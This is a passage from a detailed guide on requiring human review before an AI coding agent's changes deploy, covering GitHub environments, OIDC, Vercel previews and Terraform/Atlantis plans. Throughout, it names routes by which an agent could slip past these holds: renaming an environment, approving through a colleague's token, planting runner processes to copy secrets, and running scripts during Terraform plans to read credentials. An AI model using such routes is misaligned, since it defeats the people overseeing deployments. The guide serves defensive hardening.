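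The click may also start more than the developer wants, because GitHub provides one button for all of the pull request's waiting workflows. If the preview is among them, approving the tests also applies the migration to the shared test database, and colleagues' order pages break just as they would have without a hold.

With approval switched off, the workflows start as soon as the pull request opens. The tests empty the shared database before the developer has read any of the change. The invoice failure appears within minutes and the six fixes need no approval clicks, so the developer has passing tests much sooner. The developer can still find the edit to the test workflow when reading the change before merging, but the test data is gone. The plan has also exposed its cloud key to unreviewed code seven times.

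The shop could keep most of the speed without taking that risk. It would first move the plan's key and the shared test database's password into environments with required reviewers, then switch off the approval for Copilot. The tests would start at once on their throwaway database. If Copilot pointed them at the shared one, they would fail to connect because the job wouldn't have the password. The plan and the preview would still wait for a reviewer, but on colleagues' branches as well as Copilot's, because an environment's rules apply no matter who wrote the code.

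## Requiring a reviewer before a deployment job starts

The web shop's plan and preview will wait for a reviewer only if their environments have a rule that requires one. GitHub calls this a deployment protection rule, a condition that must be met before a job that names the environment can start. Approving a job lets it run with the environment's secrets but doesn't change what is in main. This is separate from approving a pull request, which counts towards merging it but doesn't start any waiting job.

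### The rename waits for a reviewer

An administrator of the web shop creates an environment called `production`, lists its reviewers and moves the live database's password into it. The production workflow then names the environment:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]

jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: ./migrate.sh
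        env:
          DB_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.DB_PASSWORD }}
      - run: ./release.sh
```

When a developer merges the rename, the deployment goes as follows:

1. GitHub starts the workflow and finds that the `deploy` job names `production`.
2. GitHub gives the job the status "Waiting" and shows the reviewers a request. It can also notify them in Slack or Microsoft Teams if the team has connected either.
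3. A reviewer opens the workflow run, clicks "Review deployments", selects the environment and can leave a comment.
4. If the reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy", the job starts as soon as the environment's other rules pass, and only then can it read the password. If the reviewer clicks "Reject", the workflow fails.

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six users or teams as reviewers, and approval from any one of them is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. The shop could therefore list its head of customer support, who knows when a release would be disruptive. That person can't approve Copilot's CI runs, because those need approval from someone with write access.

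If nobody approves or rejects the job within 30 days, GitHub fails it. The rename stays on main after a timeout or a rejection, so the next approved deployment will release it unless somebody reverts it first.

### Who may approve, and which branches may deploy

By default, a listed reviewer can merge the rename and then approve its deployment, so one person's mistake can pass both holds. GitHub later added an option, described in GitHub's *Actions*, that stops whoever started a run from approving its deployment. When a merge starts the run, that is the person who merged the pull request. The option doesn't cover the person who wrote the change or gave the agent its task, so if a colleague merges the rename, the developer who asked for it can still approve its deployment.

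An environment can also limit which branches may deploy. This prevents an agent from deploying its own branch by deleting the branch filter from the production workflow there. The push still starts a run, but if `production` accepts only main, GitHub refuses the job even if a reviewer would have approved it. The shop should enter main by name, because the alternative setting, "Protected branches only", allows every branch to deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules.

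Workflows that run on pull requests need a separate entry because GitHub now compares the limit with the reference that the run executes on. For a pull request, that is a temporary merge reference such as `refs/pull/42/merge`, so the environment for the shop's plan needs the pattern `refs/pull/*/merge`. Until December 2025, GitHub compared the limit with the pull request's own branch. It changed this to prevent unintended access to environment secrets.

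Limiting which branches can deploy doesn't protect against a carelessly written `pull_request_target` workflow. GitHub treats such a workflow as running on the default branch, so it passes a rule that allows only `main`, even if one of its steps fetches and runs the agent's code. A required reviewer would still have a chance to stop the deployment job before it starts.

### Timers, outside systems and administrators

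A wait timer delays a job by one minute to 30 days. It gives people time to notice a bad merge and cancel the run, but the job starts when the time is up even if no one has checked the merge. The shop could use a timer in addition to a reviewer.

A team can also leave the decision to another system, such as Datadog, a monitoring service, or ServiceNow, where many companies record planned changes. GitHub's *Creating custom deployment protection rules* explains that GitHub sends a message to a registered app when a job reaches the environment, and the app replies by approving or rejecting the deployment. The job waits for a person only if the team sets up the app to require one, for example by waiting for a manager to sign a change ticket. An app that checks only the error rate can approve the deployment without anyone reviewing it. If the app doesn't reply within 30 days, GitHub fails the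 job. These rules are still in public preview, so GitHub may change them.

Administrators can start a waiting job without approval. GitHub introduced this bypass in March 2023 as a "break glass" measure, and environments allow it by default. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, an administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environments, gives a reason and confirms. The shop can turn the bypass off for `production`, which at least prevents someone from using it in a hurry. But administrators also configure the environment, so an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's token, can remove the reviewers and then deploy.

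### What a private repository needs

The web shop's repository is private, so GitHub's paid plans decide how much of this it can use. GitHub's current documentation gives these limits for private repositories:

| Plan | Environment secrets and branch limits | Required reviewers and wait timers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No |
| Pro or Team | Yes | No |
| Enterprise | Yes | Yes |

GitHub (2025) announced that environments had become available in private repositories on all plans, which conflicts with the documentation on the Free plan. The announcement doesn't mention required reviewers, so it gives no reason to expect them on a cheaper plan.

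If the shop has the Team plan, it can limit `production` to main and keep the password there, but the merge is then the last step a person must approve. It could also replace the workflow's push trigger with `workflow_dispatch`, so that merging no longer deploys anything and each run has to be requested separately. This is weaker than a required reviewer because an agent whose token can start workflows could start the run itself.

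GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* warns that if a team on the Free plan makes a public repository private, GitHub ignores the environments' rules and secrets. A deployment job that reads its password from the environment would probably fail, but one that reads it from the repository's general secrets could run without waiting for a reviewer.

### GitLab's stricter defaults

GitLab's Premium and Ultimate plans offer a similar hold for protected environments. By default, the user who triggered the deployment can't approve it, whereas GitHub makes that restriction optional. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* also says that a deployment stays blocked until it has all the required approvals, and that a user who belongs to several approver groups can give only one approval.

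After a reviewer approves a deployment in GitLab, someone still has to run the job, and the team can decide separately who may approve and who may run it. The shop could approve the rename in the afternoon and run the migration at night, when few customers are looking at their orders. As on GitHub, powerful accounts are an exception, because a GitLab administrator can approve or reject any deployment.

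### When a job doesn't name the environment

A deployment protection rule affects only the jobs that reference its environment. Suppose the shop's production workflow has one job for the migration and another for the release, and only the release references `production`. After the merge, the migration immediately renames the live column while the release waits for a reviewer. The old code still uses the column's former name, so it fails until somebody approves the release and the new code is deployed, and the hold prolongs the outage.

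A misspelled environment name can have the same result. If a job names an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it without any rules or secrets, and the job starts immediately. An agent tidying the workflow file could remove the hold by changing `production` to `prod`, and the new name would look normal to someone reading the change.

The fix is to keep the database password only in the `production` environment. A job that leaves out the environment's name or gets it wrong then has no password, so its migration fails before it changes anything.

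GitHub added the `deployment: false` option in March 2026 so that a job can use an environment's secrets without creating a deployment record. Reviewers must still approve the job. If the environment relies on an outside app for approval, the job fails.

### When the production key is a repository secret

Workflows on every branch can still read a general secret, as StepSecurity, a security company, also warns. When the shop copies its database password into `production`, it should therefore delete the old copy and change the password, since code on any branch could already have read it.

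For cloud services, the shop can avoid storing a key at all. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard that lets one service prove an identity to another. With Amazon Web Services (AWS), it works like this:

1. The workflow grants the job `id-token: write`, a permission that only lets it request an identity token.
2. Once a reviewer has approved the job and it has started, the job asks GitHub for a signed token that describes it.
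3. The job sends the token to AWS, which compares the token's subject, a short line of text, with the conditions on the role that the job wants to use. A role is a set of permissions in AWS.
4. If the subject matches, AWS returns an access token that soon expires.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* sets out how GitHub writes the subject. For jobs in the web shop, it would be:

| The job | The subject of its token |
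|---|---|
| Names the `production` environment | `repo:shop-org/web-shop:environment:production` |
| Runs on a pull request and names no environment | `repo:shop-org/web-shop:pull_request` |
| Runs on a push to an agent's branch and names no environment | `repo:shop-org/web-shop:ref:refs/heads/agent/rename-column` |

The shop can therefore have AWS accept only the subject in the top row:

```json
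"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:shop-org/web-shop:environment:production"
}
```

The `aud` line names the service the token is for. With this condition, a job that skips the environment gets no credential from AWS, whichever branch it runs on. GitHub's instructions for AWS also show a condition ending in a wildcard, which for the shop would be `repo:shop-org/web-shop:*`. That admits every branch, pull request and environment in the repository, so the agent's tests could get production credentials before anyone had approved anything.

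AWS checks only the environment's name, and the rules for that environment exist only on GitHub. If an administrator deletes `production`, its rules are deleted too. The next job that names it creates a new `production` without reviewers, and AWS accepts that job's token because the subject is the same. The subject also omits the branch when a job names an environment, so the shop needs to set its branch limit on GitHub.

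For repositories created after 15 July 2026, GitHub adds numeric identifiers to the subject, as in `repo:shop-org@123456/web-shop@456789`, so that someone who takes over an abandoned organisation name can't produce a matching subject. Renaming or transferring an older repository also switches it to the new format. The shop's deployments would then fail until someone updated the condition. Using a wildcard in the condition to fix this would be tempting but dangerous.

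### When the runner isn't isolated

The web shop might use its own runner because the live database accepts connections only from inside the company's network. If the same machine also runs tests, an agent's test script can leave a program running in the background. The tests receive no secrets, but when a reviewer later approves a deployment, GitHub sends the password to that machine and the program copies it.

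GitHub says that jobs on a team's own runners don't run in an isolated container, even if they use environments, so it advises teams to protect environment secrets as carefully as repository secrets. A reviewer could miss this lack of isolation even after reading every line of the deployment.

Using each runner only once, as GitHub advises for privileged workflows, would prevent this. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends short-lived runners for public repositories. *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, internal guidance from the energy company Equinor, calls for dedicated machines, one job at a time and the `--ephemeral` flag. That flag limits a runner to one job, but the shop would also have to destroy the machine or container afterwards. A separate machine for deployments doesn't solve the problem if any workflow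 can use it, because a workflow on the agent's branch could then run there.

If the database can accept connections from GitHub's own runners, the shop can use those instead. The OIDC token includes a custom claim that records which kind of runner a job uses, so a cloud provider that can check this claim could refuse credentials to jobs on any other runner. GitHub says AWS doesn't support such custom claims.

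### When another service deploys from main

If a hosting service watches the shop's main branch and releases every new commit, the environment's rules don't apply to it because it doesn't use a GitHub job. Customers may already have the new version while a reviewer is still looking at a waiting job.

The shop can turn off automatic deployment in the hosting service and have the approved GitHub job start the release, using a key stored in `production`. If the service can only deploy automatically from a branch, the shop could point it at a new branch, `live`. A ruleset would let only the shop's release app update `live`, and the app's key would be a secret in `production`. The approved job would then move `live` to the commit the reviewer accepted.

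Some hosting services have an approval feature, which may be easier to set up, but the team should test it with the accounts that merge its changes. In *new feature "needs approval" triggered by kodiakhq merges*, a thread on the hosting platform Railway's forum, arnorhs reported that the platform had named the wrong person as needing approval, and suspected that the bot that merged their team's pull requests was the cause. Someone apparently from Railway replied that they had fixed a related problem but had overlooked merges by bots. The thread is about two years old, so Railway may work differently now.

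### When an agent merges through a person's account

GitHub can also misidentify who started a deployment. If a developer gives an agent the rename and the agent merges it with a colleague's token, GitHub records the colleague as having started the run. The developer can then approve the deployment without a second person looking at it, even though the shop has turned on the option that prevents self-review.

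If the option is off and the colleague is a listed reviewer, the agent may not need the developer. GitHub has accepted deployment approvals through its API since 2021, so a program with a suitable token can merge the change and then approve its release.

The agent already needs its own account for the shop's branch rules. The shop should leave that account out of every team that can approve deployments, turn on the option that prevents self-review, and keep reviewers' tokens off the agent's machine. GitHub also says that workflows should never use the SSH keys on a personal account, because those keys can write to every repository the account's owner can reach. If the agent merges under its own account, the developer who assigned the task can still approve the deployment, because that developer didn't start the run. Having a person merge the change at least prevents that person from also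 approving the deployment.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who opens the waiting run sees a graph of its jobs and can read the logs of those that have finished. On the review form, the reviewer selects which environments to approve and can leave a comment. GitHub's instructions for the form don't include reading the code, so a reviewer can approve the deployment without seeing it.

A reviewer who does read the code needs to find out what has changed since the last deployment. A pull request shows one proposed change, but deploying a commit on main releases everything merged since then. Suppose colleagues merge a new page footer and a correction to the tax calculation while the rename is waiting. Each merge starts its own run. If the reviewer approves only the latest run, all three changes go live, even if they have looked only at the tax correction.

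The two older runs are still waiting, and approving them later is risky. The rename's run would deploy main as it stood before the other changes, so the footer would disappear and the old tax calculation would return. The reviewer should reject those runs.

A concurrency group can remove some of these leftovers. If the shop adds `concurrency: production` to the job, GitHub runs one job in the group at a time and queues at most one more. Suppose the rename's deployment is running and the footer's is queued. When someone merges the tax correction, GitHub cancels the footer's deployment and queues the new one instead. The new deployment includes the footer change, so one approval covers both.

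To see everything an approval would release, the reviewer can compare the waiting commit with the last deployed one, which is listed in the environment's deployment history. The shop shouldn't use `deployment: false` for production jobs, because the history would then omit those releases and the comparison would start from the wrong commit. The comparison shows only changes to files, so the reviewer may also want a dry-run plan of what the deployment would do to the live servers and database.

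## Previews and dry runs: seeing the effect before it is real

A diff shows which lines changed, and the reviewer has to work out what those lines will do. A preview deployment lets the reviewer try the change in a running application, and a dry-run plan lists what a tool would alter in the live servers and databases.

Previews and plans don't hold a change back by themselves. If the web shop's plan lists the live database for deletion, the deployment still goes ahead unless a rule makes it wait until someone reads the plan and approves it. Producing a preview or plan can also do harm, because it runs the agent's code, often with credentials, before anyone has approved that code.

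### From a push to a temporary address

Suppose the web shop moves its previews from a GitHub workflow to Vercel, a hosting platform that builds websites directly from a repository. Vercel's *Environments* and Vercel's guide to GitHub projects describe what would happen to the rename:

1. The agent pushes `agent/rename-column`. Vercel deploys every push by default, and a push to any branch except the production branch produces a preview.
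2. Vercel builds the application with the environment variables that the team has set for previews. Environment variables are named settings, such as a database address or a key, that a program reads when it runs.
3. Vercel posts a link to the preview in a comment on the pull request.
4. A reviewer opens the link and tries the order page. In new projects, visitors have to log in with a Vercel account that has access to the project.
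5. The agent pushes several fixes. Vercel finishes the build in progress, builds the newest commit and cancels the builds queued in between.

The preview has two addresses. The branch address, which would look like `web-shop-git-agent-rename-column-shop-org.vercel.app`, always shows the newest version of the branch, while the commit address stays with one commit. The commit address is better for review. If a reviewer tests the order page at the branch address in the morning and the agent pushes another commit before the reviewer approves the pull request in the afternoon, the reviewer may be approving code that nobody has tried.

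Merging the pull request doesn't necessarily remove the preview. Vercel deletes old deployments after a retention period that the team can set, but always keeps the latest preview of each active branch and the last 20 working deployments outside production. According to Vercel's *Deployment Retention*, the team can restore a deleted deployment for 30 days if it built successfully. Deleting a preview doesn't remove anything it wrote to a database or another service, so the team has to clean that up separately.

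New projects are an exception, because Vercel treats a project's first deployment as a production deployment and builds it with the production variables, even if it comes from a side branch or from the command `vercel deploy --target=preview`. An agent asked for a quick preview of a new site would therefore put the site into production. The same happens if someone deletes every deployment in an existing project, because Vercel counts the next one as the first. A person should make the first deployment, from main, before an agent gets access to the project.

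### What a preview can share with production

A preview has its own address, but it may use the same services as the live site:

| Shared with production | What the rename's preview could do | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Rename the column that the live shop is using | A separate database with its own password |
| Payment provider | Charge a real card when a reviewer places a test order | The provider's test mode and test keys |
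| Outgoing email | Send a confirmation of a test order to a real customer | A mail service that catches messages instead of delivering them |
| File storage | Overwrite customers' invoices | A separate storage area |
| Cloud key | Change anything that the key permits | A key that covers only preview resources |

Vercel keeps separate lists of variables for previews and production, and a team can give a single branch its own values. But Vercel can't detect what a value points to. If a preview fails because it has no database address, and a developer copies the production address into the preview list, every later preview uses the live database. A team can make the same mistake by importing variables from another environment into a custom one such as `staging`, and Vercel advises checking the values afterwards.

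Separate keys also limit what the agent's code can steal or break, since that code can read every variable its preview receives.

The shop's previews also share one test database, so the rename in one preview could break the others. Database branching solves this by giving each preview its own copy, called a branch, which starts with the original's structure and data and can then change independently. Neon, a hosted database service, creates branches quickly even for large databases, because a branch uses the original's stored data until one of the two changes. The shop could create a branch for each pull request, connect the preview to it, run the migration there and delete the branch when the pull request closes.

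The program that creates these copies needs a key to the database service. That key may also give access to the live database, so it shouldn't be in a job that runs the agent's code. Copying production data also gives unreviewed code the names and addresses of real customers. The shop can replace personal details with invented ones before making the copies, or it can copy only the structure and add a few made-up orders. The second is simpler and safer, but a preview with only a few orders is a weak test of a migration.

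Giving each preview its own database has another small drawback. On the shared test database, colleagues' broken previews were a sign that the live shop would fail in the same way between the migration and the release. With separate databases, only the new code runs against the new column, so the previews no longer reveal this problem. A reviewer can still check for it by running the current version of the shop against the migrated copy.

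### Approval before the preview goes up

Hosting platforms hold previews for approval mainly when the code comes from outside contributors:

- **Vercel** requires a team member to authorise the deployment of a pull request from a fork. Vercel's *Security settings* explains that this protects the project's environment variables and its OIDC token. The team can switch the protection off.
- **Netlify**, another hosting platform, asks for approval by default before it builds what it calls an untrusted deploy. Teams can instead let these builds run without sensitive variables, or without any restrictions. Netlify offers the policy only for sites connected to public repositories.
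- **Cloudflare Pages**, according to Cloudflare's *Preview deployments*, creates automatic previews only for pull requests that come from the repository itself.

None of this would delay the rename, because the agent works on a branch in the shop's own private repository. Netlify comes closest to covering agents. It counts bots and automated services from outside the team as untrusted, so on a public project an agent with its own account might have to wait. But Netlify also builds previews for agents that run on its own platform. Netlify's *Compare preview options* lists an "agent run" beside pull requests as a way to start a preview, and anyone with the address can open the preview unless the team protects it.

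If the shop wants a person to approve each preview, it can disconnect Vercel from the repository and deploy from a GitHub workflow instead. In the workflow, `vercel build` makes the build on the runner and `vercel deploy --prebuilt` uploads it. The job can then use an environment with required reviewers. The shop also has to turn off Vercel's automatic deployments, or Vercel will keep publishing every push without approval.

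Approving every preview would slow down an agent that uses previews to check its own work. Vercel gives agents several ways past the login page, including a tool that fetches a protected page, a temporary link that a browser can open, and a secret that the agent sends with each request. An agent with this access can load the order page, see an error and push a fix before a person looks at it. The shop is probably better off with isolated databases and worthless keys than with a reviewer approving each preview, as long as the agent can't change which keys the preview gets.

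### The build that customers will get

A reviewer who tries a preview is testing a slightly different build from the one customers will use. When a team promotes a preview to production, Vercel rebuilds the application with the production environment variables, so a wrong value in one of those variables goes unnoticed until the release.

Vercel also lets a team stage a production deployment. If the team turns off the automatic assignment of its production addresses, each deployment from main waits at its own generated address until someone promotes it. Vercel doesn't rebuild when it promotes a deployment, so customers get the build that the reviewer tried.

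Vercel warns that testing a staged deployment can reach production services and data, since it uses the production variables. This means a test order placed there is a real order. The column rename could do more damage, because many teams run migrations as part of the build. If the shop does this, Vercel renames the live column while it builds the staged version. The old version of the shop then breaks at once, even though the reviewer still sees the staged version marked as waiting for promotion. The shop should run its migration in a separate job with its own hold.

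### Reading a Terraform plan

A preview of the shop's pages doesn't show the servers and databases that the agent's infrastructure files define. The shop manages those with HashiCorp's Terraform. A team describes the infrastructure it wants, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes cloud resources to match. It works through plugins called providers, such as the one for AWS, and keeps a record of what it manages, called the state.

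By default, as HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out, Terraform makes a plan in three steps:

1. It reads the current condition of everything it manages and brings its state up to date.
2. It compares the team's configuration with that state.
3. It lists the actions that would make the infrastructure match the configuration.

Suppose the shop's live database is named `cust_orders`. While updating the nightly export, the agent replaces every `cust` in the infrastructure files with `customer_id`, including the one in the database's name. In the diff, this looks like one more renamed word. The plan might contain these lines, which are invented but follow Terraform's format:

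```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address = "orders.a1b2.eu-west-1.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ db_name = "cust_orders" -> "customer_id_orders" # forces replacement
    }

  # aws_lambda_function.nightly_export will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_lambda_function" "nightly_export" {
      ~ environment {
          ~ variables = {
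              ~ "ORDER_COLUMN" = "cust" -> "customer_id"
            }
        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The `~` sign marks something Terraform would update in place, such as the export. The `-/+` sign means Terraform would destroy the database and then create a new, empty one. The comment `# forces replacement` marks the line responsible. AWS can't change this name on an existing database, so Terraform can match the configuration only by replacing the database.

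The plan's last line counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction, so "1 to add, 1 to destroy" can look as if nothing is lost. A reviewer short of time should first search the plan for "must be replaced" and "will be destroyed".

Two settings can stop the deletion even if the reviewer misses it. If the configuration contains `prevent_destroy` for the database, Terraform returns an error instead of making a plan that would destroy it, though an agent that can edit the file can remove the line. AWS's deletion protection is outside the repository. When it is on, AWS rejects the deletion and the apply fails.

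### Applying the plan that someone read

Terraform makes two kinds of plan. A speculative plan only describes what would happen, and nobody can apply it. A saved plan is a file that Terraform can later carry out. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends this sequence for automated deployments:

```
terraform init -input=false
terraform plan -out=tfplan -input=false
# a person reads the plan here
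terraform apply -input=false tfplan
```

When Terraform applies `tfplan`, it makes only the changes listed there, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains. Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it changes anything, but HashiCorp's *Command: apply* says Terraform skips this step when given a saved plan, because passing the file counts as approval. If these four lines are in one script, the script runs without stopping at the comment in the middle.

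The shop therefore needs two jobs. The first makes the plan, saves it to a file and prints it in the job's log. The second references the `production` environment, so it waits until a reviewer has read the log and approved. It must then apply the saved file, because if it runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` without that file, Terraform makes a new plan and applies it immediately, and the new plan may differ from the one the reviewer read.

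To move the file between two machines, HashiCorp advises copying the whole working folder to the same path on the second machine, which must have the same operating system, processor type and provider versions. The file contains the full configuration, the state and any variables, with passwords in plain text even where Terraform hides them in the log. So the shop shouldn't store it where everyone with access to the repository can download it.

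Terraform rejects outdated plans. Each version of the state has a serial number, and a saved plan records the number it was based on. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, that number must exactly match the current state's when someone applies the plan. If a colleague applies another change while the rename is waiting for approval, Terraform rejects the rename's plan, and the shop has to make and approve a new one. For this reason, HashiCorp recommends allowing only one open plan at a time.

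The serial number changes only when the state does. If somebody enlarges the database by hand in the AWS console, the state stays the same, and Terraform still accepts the old plan. According to *terraform plan Command*, a guide from the hosting company phoenixNAP, applying a saved plan runs its exact changes without checking the cloud again. Applying a plan made before a weekend could therefore undo an emergency repair made since. Teams can avoid this by approving plans soon after making them and discarding old ones.

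### Plans on pull requests

The plan in the shop's pull request is speculative. It helps the reviewer decide whether to merge, and Terraform makes another plan from main after the merge. HashiCorp advises checking that second plan too, because the infrastructure may have changed in between.

A plan made from an old branch can also mislead. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, compares the files on the pull request's branch with the current state. Suppose a colleague adds a cache server through main after the agent has created its branch. The agent's files don't mention the server, so the plan lists it for destruction, although merging the pull request would not remove it. HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow* suggests updating the branch to get a more accurate plan. The shop's plan workflow is less prone to this problem because GitHub runs it on a trial merge with main.

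Reviewers also need to open the plan, since the status shown on the pull request means little. HCP Terraform posts a passing status if it skips the plan because the change affects none of the folders it watches. It also leaves the status as passing if the plan succeeds but the later apply fails. A GitHub reviewer without the right permissions in HCP Terraform sees only the status, not the plan.

The agent can make a plan less accurate by editing the script that produces it. The option `-refresh=false` speeds up planning by not checking the real infrastructure, and HashiCorp warns that the result may be incomplete or wrong. The option `-target` limits the plan to chosen items. An agent might innocently add either option to get past a slow or failing plan.

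### Review before apply in HCP Terraform and Atlantis

Some tools build in a pause between plan and apply. In HCP Terraform, a merge to main starts a run, which makes a plan and then stops until someone clicks "Confirm & Apply" or "Discard Plan". The run keeps the version of the code it started with, so later commits don't affect it. According to HashiCorp's *Remote operations*, the apply uses the output of that plan. Until someone decides, no other ordinary run can start in the same workspace, which is the set of infrastructure, variables and state that one configuration controls.

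The shop can turn this hold off with a setting called auto apply. Terraform then carries out every plan that has no errors, including the plan to replace the orders database.

Atlantis, which runs Terraform from pull request comments, applies changes before they are merged. It posts a plan when a pull request opens, and someone then comments `atlantis apply`. Atlantis' *Terraform and the Dangers of Applying Locally* explains that an apply often fails even though the plan succeeded, and that applying before the merge lets the developer fix the problem in the same pull request. In the meantime, Atlantis locks that part of the infrastructure to keep out other people's changes.

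Whether the comment needs an approval depends on the configuration. Atlantis' *Command Requirements* lists three conditions that a team can set:

- `approved`: someone other than the author has approved the pull request.
- `mergeable`: the platform would allow the merge.
- `undiverged`: the branch contains the latest changes from the branch it will merge into.

GitLab requires both `approved` and `mergeable` for its own infrastructure, according to its *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments*. Using both makes sense because approval from a colleague who isn't a code owner can satisfy `approved`, while `mergeable` enforces whatever rules protect main. With no conditions set, an agent that can comment on its own pull request can apply its own plan.

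For the rename, it matters whether the infrastructure change or the migration happens first. With Atlantis, the nightly export would look for `customer_id` as soon as someone applied the plan, but the live column is still `cust` until the merge starts the migration. If the pull request stays open overnight after the plan is applied, the export fails. HCP Terraform leaves a different gap, because the merge starts the migration while the infrastructure change waits for someone to confirm it.

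### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system that runs applications in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. A team sends it files that describe what should run, and its command-line tool, `kubectl`, can test such a file first:

```
kubectl diff -f web-shop.yaml
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f web-shop.yaml
```

With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster fills in default values, checks the file for errors and applies its own policies, much as it would for a real request, but doesn't save the result. The weaker `--dry-run=client` never sends the change to the cluster for these checks, so it misses a policy that would reject the change. `kubectl diff` uses the server's dry run to show, line by line, how the change would alter the live settings.

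For the rename, the diff would show a new version number for the shop's container and perhaps a changed setting, but not whether the new container starts, the cluster has room for it, or the order page works.

Kubernetes differs from Terraform in two important ways. It has no saved plan, so the command that applies the change recomputes it, and the live settings may have changed since the reviewer saw the diff. A dry run also needs the same permissions as the real change, so a credential that lets an agent run `kubectl diff` on the live cluster also lets it deploy there. If the shop wants diffs on the agent's pull requests, a separate job should produce them, using a credential that the agent's code can't read.

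### What a plan cannot predict

Some values don't exist until the cloud service creates them. Terraform prints `(known after apply)` in their place, as it did for the address of the replacement database. The reviewer can't check whether the shop's other settings will work with that address until the change is applied.

Terraform predicts changes only to things in its state. It manages the shop's database as one item and has no record of the tables and columns inside. If the agent had left the infrastructure files alone, the plan would report no changes, even though the migration would rename a column that customers depend on. The `-detailed-exitcode` option lets a script tell an empty plan from one with changes, so it can request review only when there are changes to read. The shop shouldn't use it to skip approval of the migration. Many migration tools can print the database commands they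 would run, and the reviewer should see those too.

A Terraform configuration can also include commands that run when Terraform creates an item. The plan shows that Terraform would create the item, but not what the command would do.

A correct plan can also fail halfway. According to Atlantis, the usual causes are dependencies between items and formats that only the cloud service enforces. Terraform doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. In the replacement above, AWS could delete the old database and then reject a setting for the new one, leaving the shop with no database.

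### When the plan needs a hold of its own

People tend to think of planning as safe because it changes nothing, but Terraform runs code to make a plan. An agent could add these lines to the shop's configuration:

```hcl
data "external" "check" {
  program = ["./check.sh"]
}
```

This tells Terraform to get information by running `check.sh`, normally during the plan. The script can read whatever credentials the plan has. A provider is also a program, so a configuration that names a malicious provider has the same effect. Atlantis' *Security* therefore warns that requiring approval for the apply is not enough for a team that worries about malicious pull requests.

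In HCP Terraform, plan and apply run with the same access to variables and state, and HashiCorp's *Security model* treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write. It describes the separate plan permission as protection against accidents. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it on the screen, but a running plan can still read it. HashiCorp says the service does not defend against malicious commits in a connected repository, and it tells teams to control who can write to the repository. A team that lets an agent push branches there has given it write access.

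HCP Terraform doesn't plan pull requests from forks, but it plans those from the repository's own branches by default, and that includes the agent's. The shop has several ways to reduce the danger:

- **A person reads the diff before the plan runs.** The shop already has this if the plan's key belongs to an environment with required reviewers. In HCP Terraform, it can switch off automatic plans for pull requests. Atlantis suggests requiring a thumbs-up on the pull request first.
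- **The plan gets a read-only credential.** HashiCorp mentions this as an option. The plan can then change nothing in the cloud, though it can still read the state, which may contain the database password.
- **The machine that plans has no open internet access.** Atlantis recommends installing approved providers in advance and blocking outbound traffic, so a script has nowhere to send what it reads.

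The first option takes the most time, because the reviewer approves once to see the plan and again to apply it. With a read-only credential and a closed network, the shop could reasonably let most plans run immediately. The agent can also run `terraform validate` in its own environment, which finds many configuration errors without contacting the cloud account.

### The rename, tried and planned

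Suppose the shop has set all this up. The agent pushes the rename, and Vercel builds a preview with its own database, which contains six invented orders. The migration finishes instantly. The developer places a test order at the commit address, finds it in the list and is satisfied.

The live table has four million orders, and customers use it all day. In PostgreSQL, a common database, renaming a column is quick whatever the size of the table, but the command must wait for queries already running on the table to finish, and new queries wait behind it. A long sales report could hold up the whole shop for minutes. Nothing else was running against the preview's database, so the developer could not have seen this delay there.

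A colleague then reads the agent's changes and lets the plan run. The plan shows `-/+` beside the orders database. The colleague asks the agent to restore the old database name, and the next plan ends with "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". After the merge, the final plan is the same, and a reviewer approves it. The preview would not have caught this mistake, because Vercel doesn't build the shop's AWS database.

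The release goes out in the evening, and the order page works. The next morning, the warehouse can't print shipping labels. A small program written years ago prints them, and it reads `cust` directly from the live database. The preview didn't include that program, and Terraform has never managed it. Searching the shop's own repository wouldn't have found it either, because the program is in a different one.

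If the shop had kept a log of recent queries to the live database, a search for `cust` would have turned up one from the label printer every few minutes. A reviewer, or an agent with read-only access to the log, could do that search quickly before the merge. Without such a log, the shop can split the rename into two releases and keep the old column until it has found everything that still reads it.

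## What an approval records, and who gave it

An approval is a platform's record that an account accepted a change or a job at a given time. GitHub doesn't record whether a person judged that the change should go ahead. Before the rename went live, a developer tried the preview and a colleague read the plan, and each then gave an approval. GitHub would have recorded the same approvals if they had clicked without looking, or if an agent had submitted them through their accounts.

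### The fields of an approval

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists what GitHub stores when someone reviews a pull request. For the rename, the main fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "user": { "login": "shop-developer", "type": "User" },
  "state": "APPROVED",
  "commit_id": "ecdd80bb57125d7ba9641ffaa4d7d2c19d3f3091",
  "submitted_at": "2026-10-05T14:12:09Z"
}
```

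A GitHub approval records the account, the verdict, the revision of the code and the time. The `type` field distinguishes ordinary accounts from registered bots, but the record doesn't show whether an approval came from a person or from a program using that person's token. Any program can submit an approval if its token has write access to pull requests. If the program doesn't name a commit, GitHub fills in the newest one, so the commit in the record isn't evidence that anyone read that version.

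An approval counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. Until 2023, approvals from several pull requests could add up if their branches pointed to the same commit, so a team could merge a pull request that nobody had approved (GitHub, 2023).

### Who merged and who decided

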